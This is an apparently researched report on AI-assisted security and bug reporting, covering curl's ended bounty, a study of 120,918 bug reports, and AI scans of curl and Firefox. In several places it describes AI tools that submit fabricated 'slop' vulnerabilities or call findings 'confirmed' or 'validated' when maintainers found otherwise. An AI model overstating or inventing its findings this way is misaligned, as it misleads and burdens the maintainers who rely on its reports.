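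Public ridicule had some effect, but not enough. In his newsletter *Daniel's week* of 16 January 2026, Stenberg describes a long discussion with someone he had mocked online, who said he had ruined their professional life. He thought this was exaggerated, because he knew the person only by an alias they had used once. But people can also escape the embarrassment by abandoning the alias. He conceded that these people are often ordinary humans who have been misled, and might learn from the experience. Many of them sincerely believed they were helping, so penalties designed for cheats are unlikely to deter them.

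Readers kept suggesting that curl charge for each report and perhaps refund the money if the report was good. This was the remedy closest to the fee that Laszka and colleagues had proposed, but Stenberg turned it down. He argued that international payments and refunds would create more work, and that a charge would keep out some people with real findings.

### Ending the rewards and changing platforms

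The project officially ended the bounty on 31 January 2026. Its notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, said that a bounty gave people too strong an incentive to make up problems in bad faith. Stenberg hoped the best researchers would keep reporting flaws without pay.

On 1 February the project also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, which hosts its code. In *curl security moves again* (2026), Stenberg complains that GitHub gave the team no way to publish rejected reports, label slop or discuss a report without the reporter seeing. On 1 March curl officially returned to HackerOne, still without rewards.

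In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that by late April slop was no longer a problem, even though almost every report now involved AI. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% of them were confirmed vulnerabilities. More of the other reports described real bugs than before.

| Period | Rewards | Platform | Reports | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to December 2023 | Yes | HackerOne | 415, fewer than 2 a week | 15% |
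| January to early July 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | About 2 a week | About 5% |
| Three weeks in December 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | 27 | 2 reports |
| February 2026 | No | GitHub | 8 | 1 report |
| March and April 2026 | No | HackerOne | About 8 a week by mid-April | 15–16% |

The December row adds up the figures in the newsletters of 13, 20 and 27 December 2025. It leaves out some good reports that arrived by email, so it probably makes outside reporters look a little worse than they were.

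### Did ending the rewards solve the problem?

It is unclear whether ending the bounty payments stopped the slop. The slop disappeared within about three months of the last payments, but the platform changed twice in that time and AI models were improving quickly.

The platform seems to explain much of why February 2026 was quiet. Only eight reports came in during the GitHub period, and new ones arrived immediately when HackerOne reopened, according to the newsletter of 27 February. There was no reward before or after that switch, so money cannot explain the jump. Slop had not stopped during the GitHub period, since the newsletter of 12 February mentions some in the new inbox. On 4 February, Stenberg had posted that ending the bounty might not make much difference. Even in the 13 March issue, he wrote only that slop "*may* have dropped".

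The number of real vulnerabilities reported is stronger evidence that something besides the rewards had changed. Ending rewards can raise the confirmed rate by discouraging bad reports, but it cannot make people find more flaws. At the 2025 rate, 100 reports contained at most five vulnerabilities. In spring 2026, just after the project stopped paying for vulnerabilities, it received 200 reports in the time it had previously taken to receive 100. About 31 of them were vulnerabilities, or about six times as many as before in the same length of time.

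Better AI tools are the most likely cause of the improvement in reports, and they had begun to help before the rewards ended. As of May 2025, Stenberg had not seen a valid report made with AI. By 13 December, people had used AI tools to find all three curl vulnerabilities then awaiting publication. The following April, he asked other projects whether they were also seeing more and better reports, and people from 27 of them said yes, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Wireshark. The poll was informal, and people who had noticed a change were more likely to answer. Still, curl's decision to stop paying could hardly explain the change at other projects.

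If the tools caused the improvement, reporters may be no more careful than before. Someone who submits an AI model's output without reading it will send slop when few of the flaws it reports are real, and useful reports when many are. Modern tools also often produce a working reproducer, so some checking now happens before the reporter does anything.

HackerOne's comparison of curl with other programmes also suggests that money was not the whole explanation. In the year before curl's bounty ended, reports to curl rose sharply, while reports to other open-source programmes that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, stayed about level or fell slightly. Curl itself had paid bounties for years without such a rise. Stenberg still suspected that money was a large part of the reason. Rewards may have been necessary for the increase, but they do not explain why it happened at curl in particular.

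Curl's fame may be one reason, and its use of C may be another. C code can misuse memory in ways that many newer languages prevent, and plausible reports of such errors are easy to invent. Of the 21 slop reports that Stenberg listed in July 2025, nine have titles alleging a buffer overflow, the use of memory after the program has released it, or the release of the same memory twice. Such reports are much harder to invent about Rails, which is written in Ruby. Nobody has tested this, and Stenberg leaves the question open.

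Ending the rewards could still have driven away many of the people who sent slop. Checking this would require data from spring 2026 on a similar project that kept paying. HackerOne's comparison stops too early. The Internet Bug Bounty also soon paused its payouts, according to the newsletter of 11 April 2026, and this makes a clean comparison harder to find.

The episode showed that people wanted more than money. In Laszka and colleagues' model, nobody searches for flaws if the bounty is zero, but curl received more reports than ever without one, and by mid-March no reporter had questioned the lack of a reward. People may want their name in a security advisory, a CVE number to show an employer, or points on HackerOne. Some probably just want to try out a new tool. So even after a programme stops paying, some reporters still gain if it believes their reports.

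### The July pause

Good reports also take time to handle. By late May more than one a day was arriving, four to five times the 2024 rate, and Stenberg was spending nearly all his working time on them. In *The pressure* he says his wife had, for the first time, raised concerns about his hours, and that he was worried about his teammates.

The judgements were often close. In the week before 18 April 2026, when the team already had six vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, Stenberg confirmed a seventh and then decided it was just a bug, as he recounts in the issue of that date. The team has to understand, fix and argue about a real bug of doubtful importance, whereas it can close a false report for good once someone finds the invented function.

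The project accepted no vulnerability reports from 1 July until 3 August 2026, except from customers with paid support contracts. Someone had warned Stenberg that the CVE programme's rules required curl to respond to some critical vulnerabilities within 72 hours. He replied that in an emergency the body above curl in the programme could assign a CVE number itself. Nobody ended up needing one. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), he says the pause was possibly the project's best decision in a long while.

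He also points out that no company bought a support contract to keep its access during July, and infers that commercial users weren't worried, but they may not have noticed the pause. The pause cannot show that ignoring reports for a month is safe, because an attacker who found a flaw in July would have had no reason to announce it. Stenberg said in August that he did not yet know whether anyone had gained an advantage, though he would be surprised if they had.

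On 15 September, six weeks after intake resumed, an Anthropic researcher using the company's code scanner reported curl's first high-severity vulnerability since 2023. The team confirmed it within hours and moved the next release forward by two weeks. Had the researcher reported it in early July, it would have waited nearly a month before anyone at curl looked at it. By November the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, according to Stenberg's *Actual curl rewrites in rust*, nearly as many as the bounty had produced in almost seven years.

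### Letting outsiders contest the verdict

Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws as public issues on GitHub. Only high and critical ones go privately to HackerOne. In recent years, more than 90% of submissions had quickly proved to be below high severity, so most triage now happens in public.

A maintainer labels a new issue as awaiting assessment, and anybody can then comment on whether it is a vulnerability and how serious it is. The maintainers replace the label with "none", "low" or "medium". Under the rules in *Scrutinize our assessments*, anyone who disagrees can object afterwards, and the team may reassess if the argument is convincing. Previously, the security team and the reporter discussed the claim privately, and outsiders saw the discussion only after the case was closed.

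Stenberg hopes that volunteers will share the work. He had also noticed that whenever curl announced vulnerabilities, researchers immediately used AI to search the fixes for mistakes and omissions. He would prefer them to do that before the release. He admits that each report takes as much work as before. In his posts up to early December, he does not mention any verdict being reversed because of an outsider's objection. The public comments are also not fully independent second opinions, because people can read what others have written before making up their minds.

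Attackers can also read the discussion. The team already published fixes for minor flaws before a release, but without saying that they were related to security. Now an attacker can learn what the flaw is while most users are still running the old version. Stenberg regrets this, so he limits the policy to less serious flaws.

Some people worried that a reporter might mistake a serious flaw for a minor one and publish it. Stenberg considers the risk low because it is "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem, as he writes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. If he is right, the team can usually trust a claim of low severity, since people who stand to gain from a high rating have little reason to ask for a low one, but it learns very little from a claim of critical severity. Looking back on the bounty in his FOSDEM talk, Stenberg joked that reporters labelled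 every report critical because they all dreamed of the $10,000.

But people can understate a flaw by accident if they do not see everything an attacker could do with it. In the high-severity vulnerability from September, for example, curl could keep using a piece of memory after releasing it. Most attempted attacks would have caused a crash, and a malicious server could have run its own code only under a long list of conditions. Someone who had found only the crash might reasonably have rated the flaw medium and, under the new policy, posted it in public.

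### What stops curl from dismissing minor flaws

The team considered rejecting all low-severity reports, which would have removed a lot of work. Stenberg says it decided against this because of the CVE programme's appeals process. Curl is authorised to assign CVE numbers for its own software, but if it refuses one for a real vulnerability, someone else can assign it. Before curl had this authority, an outsider had registered an old curl bug as CVE-2020-19909 without involving the project, which learned of it in August 2023 from a message to its mailing list.

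The first formal appeal against one of curl's own decisions concerned a bug in how it checked a website's certificate, the digital document that proves a site's identity. A certificate for \*.example.com covers addresses such as www.example.com. Curl wrongly accepted it for .example.com as well, which has nothing before the first dot. The internet's normal address system does not allow such names, so an attacker would have needed some other way to make the victim's computer find one, as well as a server with a matching certificate. The team fixed the bug on 8 December 2025 but regarded the danger as "lower than LOW" and refused to give it a CVE number.

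The reporter appealed to MITRE, the American non-profit that decides such disputes, and the curl team heard about it on 10 February 2026. Stenberg (2026) writes in *a CVE dispute* that MITRE asked for the team's reasons then, and again on 28 May and 15 June. Each time he sent much the same answer and a link to the same discussion. On 24 June MITRE ruled that the bug would get no CVE number.

Stenberg defends strictness by arguing that every CVE number makes security teams around the world check and update their copies of curl, even if no attacker could ever use the flaw. This does create work for them, but the curl team also saves itself work whenever it declines to assign a number. The CVE programme's rules favour assigning a number in doubtful cases, but the team has been raising its standard for low severity. In November it applied the stricter standard to 45 findings from Anthropic's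 scanner and accepted five. The share of reports confirmed in late 2026 is therefore not directly comparable with the share confirmed in April.

The appeals process limits the team's freedom to refuse, because the team has to be able to defend a refusal to someone outside the project. It is hard to tell from one case how closely MITRE examines that defence. MITRE took more than four months to rule, and the only reasoning it gave was a summary of curl's explanation, with which it agreed.

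## A study of 120,918 bug reports: what separates the valid from the well written

Curl's confirmed rate fell and then recovered, but curl is only one project. In *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), Liu, Lyu and colleagues followed bug reports in 101 open-source projects from January 2024 to September 2026. They recorded whether AI had helped to find, investigate or write up each bug, and whether the maintainers confirmed it. Reports that involved AI were better presented than the rest, but maintainers did not confirm them more often.

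The study covers bugs of every kind, not only security flaws. About two thirds of the reports came from people who ran into a problem while using the software, so most of them presumably wanted a fix and had no bounty to gain. Liu and colleagues also treat the maintainer's verdict as correct, so they can't count wrong acceptances or rejections. Their "invalid" category includes duplicates, bugs already fixed, and reports that broke a submission rule.

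### How the researchers labelled and compared the reports

Liu and colleagues started with the 100 most popular GitHub projects in each of eight programming languages. They kept the 376 that had between 500 and 4,000 issues over the period, picked 100 of those at random, and added the Linux kernel. These projects' trackers held 171,819 entries, of which 120,918 were bug reports rather than feature requests or questions.

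An AI model, GLM 5.3, labelled each report using its text and the discussion below it. A second model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, labelled all the reports again from the same instructions, and three human reviewers settled the cases where the two disagreed. This process would not catch errors where both models misread a discussion in the same way.

Of the 120,918 reports, 3,000 (2.5%) were labeled as involving AI. In 2,508 "AI-assisted" reports, a person encountered the bug first and AI helped afterwards. In 396 "AI-discovered" reports, AI found the bug. In the other 96, a maintainer suspected AI involvement but had no confirmation. The share of reports involving AI grew from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026.

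The true share is probably higher, because the labels depend largely on people mentioning that they used AI. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) examined nearly 1,800 proposed code changes that maintainers had flagged as slop and found that only 13.9% disclosed AI use at the outset. People who send slop may be less candid than others, but the reports without known AI involvement must still include some that AI helped to write, which would tend to hide differences between the two groups.

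AI use also varies between projects. Python projects received 47.5% of the AI-involved reports but 23.8% of all reports. Suppose that project A confirms 80% of its reports and project B confirms 40%, regardless of whether AI was involved. If 80 of 100 AI-involved reports go to A, and 80 of 100 other reports go to B, then 72% of the AI-involved reports will be confirmed and 48% of the others. To keep differences between projects from skewing the comparison, Liu and colleagues compared the two groups within the same project and the same three-month quarter. They averaged the differences, giving more weight to the quarters and projects with more AI-involved reports.

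### More complete, but no more often valid

Liu and colleagues looked for seven elements in each report: a summary, the affected component, the conditions that trigger the bug, steps to reproduce it, what happened, what should have happened, and the software environment. They rated a report as high quality if all seven were concrete enough for someone to investigate the bug without major guesswork. Of the AI-involved reports, 50.7% met that standard, compared with 33.8% of the others. About half of this gap came from differences between projects and periods. Within the same project and quarter, the gap was 8.7 percentage points.

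Within the same project and quarter, AI-involved reports were valid about as often as the others. Their rate was 0.4 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be chance. They were ahead in the overall comparison of decided reports, meaning those that a maintainer had clearly confirmed or rejected, where 61.0% of the AI-involved reports were valid, compared with 51.3% of the others.

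| Reports | High quality | Valid | Invalid | No clear verdict | Valid among decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted | 50.0% | 32.5% | 20.6% | 47.0% | 61.2% |
| AI-discovered | 56.3% | 25.5% | 12.1% | 62.4% | 67.8% |
| Suspected AI | 45.8% | 22.9% | 36.5% | 40.6% | 38.6% |
| No known AI | 33.8% | 29.2% | 27.8% | 43.0% | 51.3% |

These figures are unadjusted. A maintainer who has just found a report to be nonsense is more likely to suspect that AI wrote it, so the poor result for suspected reports doesn't show that maintainers are good at spotting AI.

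Two of the reports show how little presentation can reveal about whether a finding is valid. In January 2026 the project Browser-use received ten findings from a tool called Argus Security, which ran on the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The report advertised a six-phase analysis and said that a review by several AI agents had already removed 23.1% of false positives. It described as "validated" a scenario in which an attacker who controlled the variable holding an address could make the program fetch data from an address of their choice. Someone from the project replied that the variable was a constant that always pointed to GitHub.

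In March someone told OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that its code for RISC-V processors had a check for missing keys backwards. The reporter admitted they were not a RISC-V expert and mentioned, with a smiley, that Claude had found the problem. A maintainer apologised for the mistake and promised a fix and new tests. This report looked far less professional than the first, but it identified a single check and explained what was wrong with it, so a maintainer could compare the claim with the code.

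### What an odds ratio of 2.25 means

Liu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the 68,773 decided reports to find out which features went with a valid verdict, and they give the results as odds ratios. The odds are the number of valid reports for every invalid one, so if 60 of 100 reports are valid, the odds are 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5. An odds ratio multiplies the odds, so a ratio of 2.25 raises odds of 1.5 to 3.375, which is a 77% chance of being valid (3.375 ÷ 4.375).

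People often misread odds ratios as ratios of probabilities. An odds ratio of 2.25 does not make a report 2.25 times as likely to be valid, which would be impossible when the starting chance is 60%. *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* gives the example of a drug trial in which 85% of treated patients survive and 70% of those on a placebo do. The odds ratio is 2.4, but the treated patients are only 1.2 times as likely to survive.

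The model gave these results for the tasks that AI helped reporters with:

| Task | Odds ratio | 95% interval | What a 60% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction and testing | 2.25 | 1.16 to 4.38 | 77% |
| Diagnosing the problem | 1.42 | 1.07 to 1.87 | 68% |
| Recommending a fix | 1.36 | 1.02 to 1.82 | 67% |
| Writing the report | 1.05 | 0.78 to 1.41 | 61% |
| Looking up information | 0.93 | 0.72 to 1.20 | 58% |
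| Supporting debugging | 0.66 | 0.39 to 1.12 | 50% |

An odds ratio of 1 means no association. Only reproduction and diagnosis remained statistically significant after Liu and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons.

The estimate for reproduction is imprecise because it depends on few reports. AI helped with reproduction in about 265 reports, and only about 140 of those had a verdict if maintainers decided them as often as other AI-assisted reports. At the low end of the interval, a 60% chance would rise only to 64%.

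The model may also understate the benefit of writing help, because it compares reports of the same quality level. If AI makes reports more complete, and maintainers confirm complete reports more often, the model counts that benefit as an effect of completeness. But the unadjusted figures make a large hidden benefit unlikely. When AI had helped with the writing, 63.9% of decided reports were valid, compared with 61.2% of all AI-assisted ones and 81.2% of those where AI had helped with reproduction.

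Using AI to reproduce bugs may help partly by keeping bad reports from being submitted. Someone who asks an AI model to reproduce a bug may decide not to report it if the attempt fails. Checking has the same effect in Laszka and colleagues' model. Rules that require a reproducer are meant to force this check on people who would otherwise skip it.

AI-written reproducers still need testing. Liu and colleagues found 34 that were explicitly AI-generated, and maintainers rejected eight of them (23.5%), compared with 5.1% of other reproducers. With so few cases, the odds ratio could be anywhere from about 3 to 19. Maintainers also used the AI-generated ones somewhat more often (38% against 27%) and asked for missing details less often (38% against 58%), although chance could explain both differences. Perhaps ordinary reproducers tend to lack something, such as a version number, while AI-generated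 ones look complete but are more often wrong.

Even in reports they confirmed as valid, maintainers rejected or corrected about a third of the technical claims and a third of the proposed fixes. A valid report may therefore be right that something is broken but wrong about why.

### Why good writing stopped being a sign of care

Before language models, maintainers could learn something from how well a report was written. A clear and detailed report took time, and few people would spend an evening describing a suspicion they hadn't investigated. Economists call this a costly signal, which is informative because sending it is harder or less rewarding for people who have nothing good to offer.

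For *What Makes a Good Bug Report?*, Zimmermann et al. (2010) had developers at Apache, Eclipse and Mozilla rate bug reports, then looked for features that predicted the ratings. At least one measure of readability was among the top three predictors in each project. In a sample of 150,000 reports, developers also fixed bugs faster when the reports were easier to read. These results suggest that developers had reasons to value good writing, but neither concerns whether a report was true, and readable reports are helpful whether or not they show care.

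An AI model can write up a false claim as well as a true one, in seconds. *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age* (Bennée, 2026) describes the effect on QEMU, a program that emulates computers. The project had repeatedly changed its report forms to encourage more detail. AI agents now fill in these forms and often add a long analysis of the cause. One report was nearly 4,000 words long and included a test program. After reading for a while, Bennée worked out that corrupted data made the receiving program shut down, but he couldn't tell whether this was serious. He still found the text persuasive. Another reporter posted 120 plausible issues within a few minutes.

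The best evidence that easily generated text destroys a signal comes from the job market. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before language models, applicants who tailored their proposal to the job had usually put in more effort, and were more likely to complete the job if hired. Employers valued a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored as much as a bid $26 lower. After language models spread, tailoring no longer predicted who would complete the job, and employers' willingness to pay for it fell sharply. In the paper's simulation of a market without this signal, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

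Good prose may have become a bad sign in some places. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that scientific manuscripts in more complex language were more likely to be published if they were written without AI, but less likely if they showed signs of AI assistance. Some software maintainers seem to have reached the same conclusion. In 117 of the cases that Raskin and colleagues studied, a maintainer said one reason was that the proposed change looked AI-generated.

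Liu and colleagues cannot show directly that bug reports lost this signal, because their data begin in 2024, when language models were already in wide use. One result even seems to contradict the idea. Compared with medium-quality reports, high-quality reports had 1.59 times the odds of being valid, and low-quality reports had 0.56 times the odds. If easily generated text had made presentation meaningless, complete reports should be no more likely to be valid.

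One explanation is that the result mostly concerns reports written without AI. Only about 1,500 of the 68,773 decided reports, or 2%, were known to involve AI. For most of the others, filling in all seven elements presumably still took some effort.

The separate elements also fit the idea better than the overall rating does. Reports that failed to identify the affected component had 0.67 times the odds of being valid. For reports missing a trigger, expected behaviour, observed behaviour or reproduction steps, the figure was between 0.79 and 0.83. But leaving out the summary, which takes the least knowledge of the bug, made no difference. Neither did leaving out the environment, perhaps because it is easy to copy from a settings page and so is weak evidence about the reporter.

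Completeness could also matter even if it isn't a signal of anything, because a maintainer can hardly confirm a bug without knowing where it is or how to trigger it. Liu and colleagues count a report as invalid if the maintainer rejects it for lack of information. If so, AI could help by adding true details that a busy reporter would have left out, and those details would be useful however little effort they took.

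The main finding, that AI-involved reports are more complete but not more valid, doesn't settle which of these explanations is right. Among all decided reports, 60% of those rated high for completeness were valid, compared with 49% of those rated medium and 38% of those rated low. If completeness predicted validity as strongly in AI-involved reports as in others, their greater completeness should have raised their validity by only about 1.5 percentage points. The study can't detect an effect that small, because the 95% interval for the difference in validity between AI-assisted and other reports runs from 3.1 points lower to 4.7 points higher.

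So easily generated text has probably weakened the signal, but it is unclear by how much. A working reproducer should hold up better than prose, but only if someone runs it. The fabricated HTTP/3 report to curl had all seven elements and would probably have earned a high rating from anyone who only read it.

### The reports that nobody decides

The most common outcome in the study was that maintainers gave no clear verdict. This happened with 43% of reports without known AI involvement, 49% of AI-involved reports, and 62% of AI-discovered ones.

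Of the 396 AI-discovered reports, maintainers confirmed 101, rejected 48 and left 247 undecided. AI-discovered reports did better than reports without known AI among decided reports, where 68% were valid compared with 51%, but slightly worse among all reports, where 26% were confirmed compared with 29%. The true share of valid AI-discovered reports could be anywhere from 26%, if none of the undecided reports was valid, to 88%, if all of them were.

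Most AI-discovered reports got little attention. Fewer than one in five received a reply from a maintainer within 30 days. Maintainers took about two actions per report on average, such as testing the bug or asking a question, but they took 0.93 fewer on AI-discovered reports than on others in the same project and quarter. Of 160 AI-discovered reports that projects closed within 90 days, 96 had no clear verdict, and 71 of those had no comments. AI-assisted reports got 0.46 more actions each than usual, partly because maintainers had to ask more questions even though the reports were fuller.

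Liu and colleagues suggest that maintainers see little reason to investigate a possible bug that no user has run into, especially if no person is there to answer questions. About half of the AI-discovered reports came from reading source code rather than using the software. At QEMU, according to Bennée, nearly half of the open confidential issues concern parts of the code that few people maintain. These issues have been triaged, but nobody is likely to look at them again.

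If an undecided report describes a real vulnerability, users are no better off than after a wrong rejection. But an auditor who rereads only rejected reports will miss the undecided one.

Undecided reports also make progress harder to measure. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" when outcomes are known only for the cases someone chose to examine. Medicine has long had the same problem, called verification bias, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). If doctors give the definitive test to only some patients, their results can misrepresent how accurate a diagnosis is for all patients.

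In Liu and colleagues' data, the valid share of decided AI-involved reports rose by 4.9 percentage points per quarter, after they adjusted for differences between projects and AI roles. Over the same period, the undecided share grew from 43% in 2024 to 52% in the first nine months of 2026. If maintainers decide 57 of 100 reports and confirm 30, then 53% of the decided reports are valid. If they later receive 100 reports of the same quality but leave nine of the weak ones undecided instead of rejecting them, they decide 48 and still confirm 30, so the valid share rises to 63% even though the reports are no better.

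This probably explains only part of the improvement. A steady rise of 4.9 points per quarter adds up to about 49 points between early 2024 and the third quarter of 2026, far more than the ten in the example. The effect could be larger if maintainers also changed which kinds of reports they ignore. Some of the growth in undecided reports may also be due to delay, because the researchers collected the verdicts on 24 October 2026, when a report from September was less than eight weeks old. The rise in validity remained when they left out the last quarter.

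### The researchers' own 53 reports

Liu and colleagues also sent maintainers 53 reports of bugs that AI had found through fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically generated inputs until something goes wrong. Each report gave the tested version, the affected component, the smallest input that triggered the failure, the commands to run and the error trace. Before sending each report, they reran the reproducer on the latest version. Internal reviewers also checked whether the test was misusing the software, which can cause a crash even when the software has no bug. The reports disclosed the use of AI, and a person was responsible for answering the maintainers' questions.

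The maintainers confirmed 37 reports, rejected two and had not clearly decided the other 14. Liu and colleagues therefore give two success rates, 69.8% (37 of all 53 reports) and 94.9% (37 of the 39 decided reports). The first counts undecided reports as failures, so it depends on how many reports maintainers decide as well as how many they confirm. If they had decided only 38% of the 53, as they did with AI-discovered reports in the main dataset, the first rate would have been 36% even with the second still at 94.9%.

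One of the two rejected reports concerned a weakness that the maintainers did not think worth fixing. The other described failures that appeared only when the program ran with sanitizers, which are tools that stop a program at certain errors that might not otherwise crash it. Both reports described something real, and the disagreement was about whether it mattered.

Liu and colleagues compare their 69.8% with the dataset's AI-discovered reports, of which maintainers confirmed 25.5%. That comparison overstates the benefit of their method, because fuzzing has the advantage of finding a crash together with the input that caused it. In the main dataset, only 4% of AI-discovered reports came from fuzzing, and 73% of all decided fuzzing reports were valid. Their 94.9% is still a clear improvement on that 73%, but the sample is small and the researchers chose which bugs to report.

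The success rates also leave out anything the internal reviewers discarded, which can be a large share of the findings. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a recent pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. A high confirmed rate after that much checking reflects the checkers' work as well as the quality of the AI's findings.

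## AI scans of curl and Firefox: the bug is real, but is it a vulnerability?

Maintainers rejected two of Liu and colleagues' 53 fuzzing reports, although both described something real. In November 2026 the curl project disputed 45 reports from an AI scanner at once in the same way.

A curl maintainer had signed the project up for OSS Scanner, a service that the AI company Anthropic runs to search important open-source code for vulnerabilities. Early on 5 November, an automated email reported 45 vulnerabilities, of which the scanner had rated one as medium severity and 44 as low. The reports came with reproducers and, in many cases, a proposed fix.

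Stenberg posted the reports as public issues over several days to ease the load on the team. The maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, including one the scanner had rated medium. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining report described curl's correct behaviour as a flaw, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it was meant to remove.

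So only 11% of the scanner's reports described a vulnerability, but 91% described a real problem. Of the other reports curl received in 2026, 15% to 16% were vulnerabilities in the spring, and Stenberg says about 43% were ordinary bugs earlier in the year, so fewer than 60% described anything real. About one in four of those real problems was a vulnerability, compared with one in eight of the scanner's. The scanner's reports were more reliable than the others about whether something was broken but less reliable about whether it affected security, at least by the standard curl was using in November.

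### Two earlier scans of curl

In May, someone with access to Claude Mythos Preview ran it on about 178,000 lines of curl's code. Anthropic had held the model back from general release because it was so good at finding security flaws. According to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), the resulting report listed five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities". The curl security team spent hours on them and accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions.

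The report used "confirmed" to mean that the model had split the reading among several AI agents, then checked each finding against the source code before recording it. That check can catch a misread line, but it would not have caught the three documented shortcomings, because they were explained in the manual. The report was more accurate when it listed bugs that it did not consider vulnerabilities. Stenberg counted about twenty bugs altogether and found hardly any false positives.

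In early June an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits finished a week-long examination of curl in cooperation with OpenAI, presumably using OpenAI's models. Stenberg (2026) wrote in the *Daniel's week* newsletter of 12 June that this had produced 22 issues and the team was treating one as a vulnerability. The rest were bugs, unclear documentation and a few false positives. One in 22 is not a confirmed rate like the other rates, because the issues varied in severity and Stenberg doesn't say that the engineer presented all of them as vulnerabilities. It was also an early count, made within about a week of the examination.

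### What a reproducer cannot settle

The high-severity flaw that curl's team confirmed within hours in September also came from OSS Scanner. It involved uploads over HTTP/2, which lets several transfers share one connection. Curl keeps a block of memory for each transfer. A malicious server could wait for an upload to begin, make curl pause it, send part of a reply and then cancel the transfer. Curl cleaned up after the cancelled transfer but kept a pointer to its block of memory. The program using curl then released that block.

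The damage came when curl shut down the shared connection. Curl could put new data from the server into the released memory, follow the stray pointer there, and use part of that data to determine which code to run next. During this process, curl also sent the server details of its memory layout, which an attacker needs because modern operating systems randomise that layout.

The September report stood out because it showed how the bug could lead to serious harm during normal use. Curl uses HTTP/2 by default for secure addresses if the server agrees, and the victim only had to upload a file of roughly the right size. The report also included a Docker image, a packaged copy of the whole setup, so the team could reproduce the problem. Most of the November reports failed as vulnerability reports even though they had reproducers too.

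Running a reproducer shows whether the software behaves as the report says, but not whether that behaviour is wrong. In his guide for reporters, Stenberg says a documented problem probably isn't a vulnerability. Suppose a manual warns that a function does not check its input. A reproducer that passes it hostile input will work every time, but the mistake is made by programmers who ignore the warning. Because the project also writes the manual, this rule gives it some power to decide what counts as a flaw in its software.

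The behaviour can also be wrong without putting anyone at risk. In June curl fixed three bugs involving dots at the end of host names. One affected names such as "example.co.uk.", which are unusual but legal. It let a site set a cookie that curl would send to other sites under "co.uk.", and the team treated it as a vulnerability. Another bug required two dots at the end, which the internet's address system does not allow, so someone would have to set up such a name by hand. A short script could demonstrate either bug, but Stenberg mentions a CVE number only for the cookie bug.

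AI scanners produce many cases like the one with two dots. Curl's options can be combined in an almost unlimited number of ways, and Stenberg complains of reports about sequences that no real program is likely to use, or that have a bad effect every time, so any programmer would notice it immediately. When a user reports a bug after running into it, the report is evidence that somebody uses the software that way, but with a scanner's report the maintainers have to guess whether anybody does.

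Their guesses may be wrong. Stenberg says the team can't consider users' circumstances when it grades severity, because it doesn't know how people use curl. Curl has billions of installations, so someone may be running an odd combination that the team dismissed.

### Firefox, where a suspicious crash is enough

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has a different standard for what counts as a vulnerability. In early 2026, researchers at Anthropic used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to search Firefox for new flaws. By Anthropic's account, the model reported a use-after-free, the same type of error as in curl's September flaw, after 20 minutes. Three researchers checked it before they filed a report with a proposed fix. By then the model had found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser.

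Mozilla then asked Anthropic to send everything in bulk without checking each item, including crashes that Anthropic wasn't sure affected security. Anthropic eventually scanned nearly 6,000 files and sent 112 reports. Mozilla accepted 22 as vulnerabilities, 14 of them high severity. According to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), the other 90 or so concerned crashes and logic errors with no security effect. Only about 20% of the reports were confirmed as vulnerabilities, but the rest were hardly false alarms, because Mozilla had asked for crashes and had agreed to sort them itself.

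The sorting was manageable because Anthropic attached a minimal test case, a very small input that still triggers the fault. Mozilla says in *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team* that these test cases let its security team verify each problem quickly, and that engineers began fixing them within hours.

Mozilla also has a simpler test for severity, described in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. A flaw normally counts as high-severity if ordinary browsing could trigger it and a diagnostic tool reports a memory error such as a use-after-free. Mozilla generally assumes that somebody could exploit the error with enough effort, rather than building an attack to find out. This lowers the risk of dismissing a dangerous flaw and leaves more time for fixing.

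This assumption looked generous at first. Anthropic had Opus 4.6 try several hundred times to turn the flaws it had found into working attacks, at a cost of about $4,000. The model succeeded with only two flaws, and only in a test setup without some of the browser's defences. Mythos Preview did far better soon afterwards. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* describes a test on 50 known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, again with defences removed. Mythos Preview produced a working attack in 181 of 250 attempts, and Opus 4.6 in two. If Mozilla had graded the flaws in February by what an attacker could do then, many of its grades would soon have been out of date.

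Bugs that need an unlikely combination of conditions also matter more in a browser than in curl. One of the Firefox fixes that Mozilla made public was for a 15-year-old bug that appears only when edge cases in distant parts of the browser coincide. An attacker can write a web page that makes them coincide, and the victim only has to visit it, so dismissing the bug as improbable could be reckless. With curl, the application's programmer usually chooses the options and the attacker controls only what the server sends back, so improbability might be a sound reason to dismiss a similar report.

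Accepting a flaw probably also takes less work for Mozilla than for curl. Mozilla groups internally found bugs under shared CVE numbers, one of which covers 154 bugs in Firefox 150. The curl project writes a separate advisory for every vulnerability, with the flaw's history and the affected versions.

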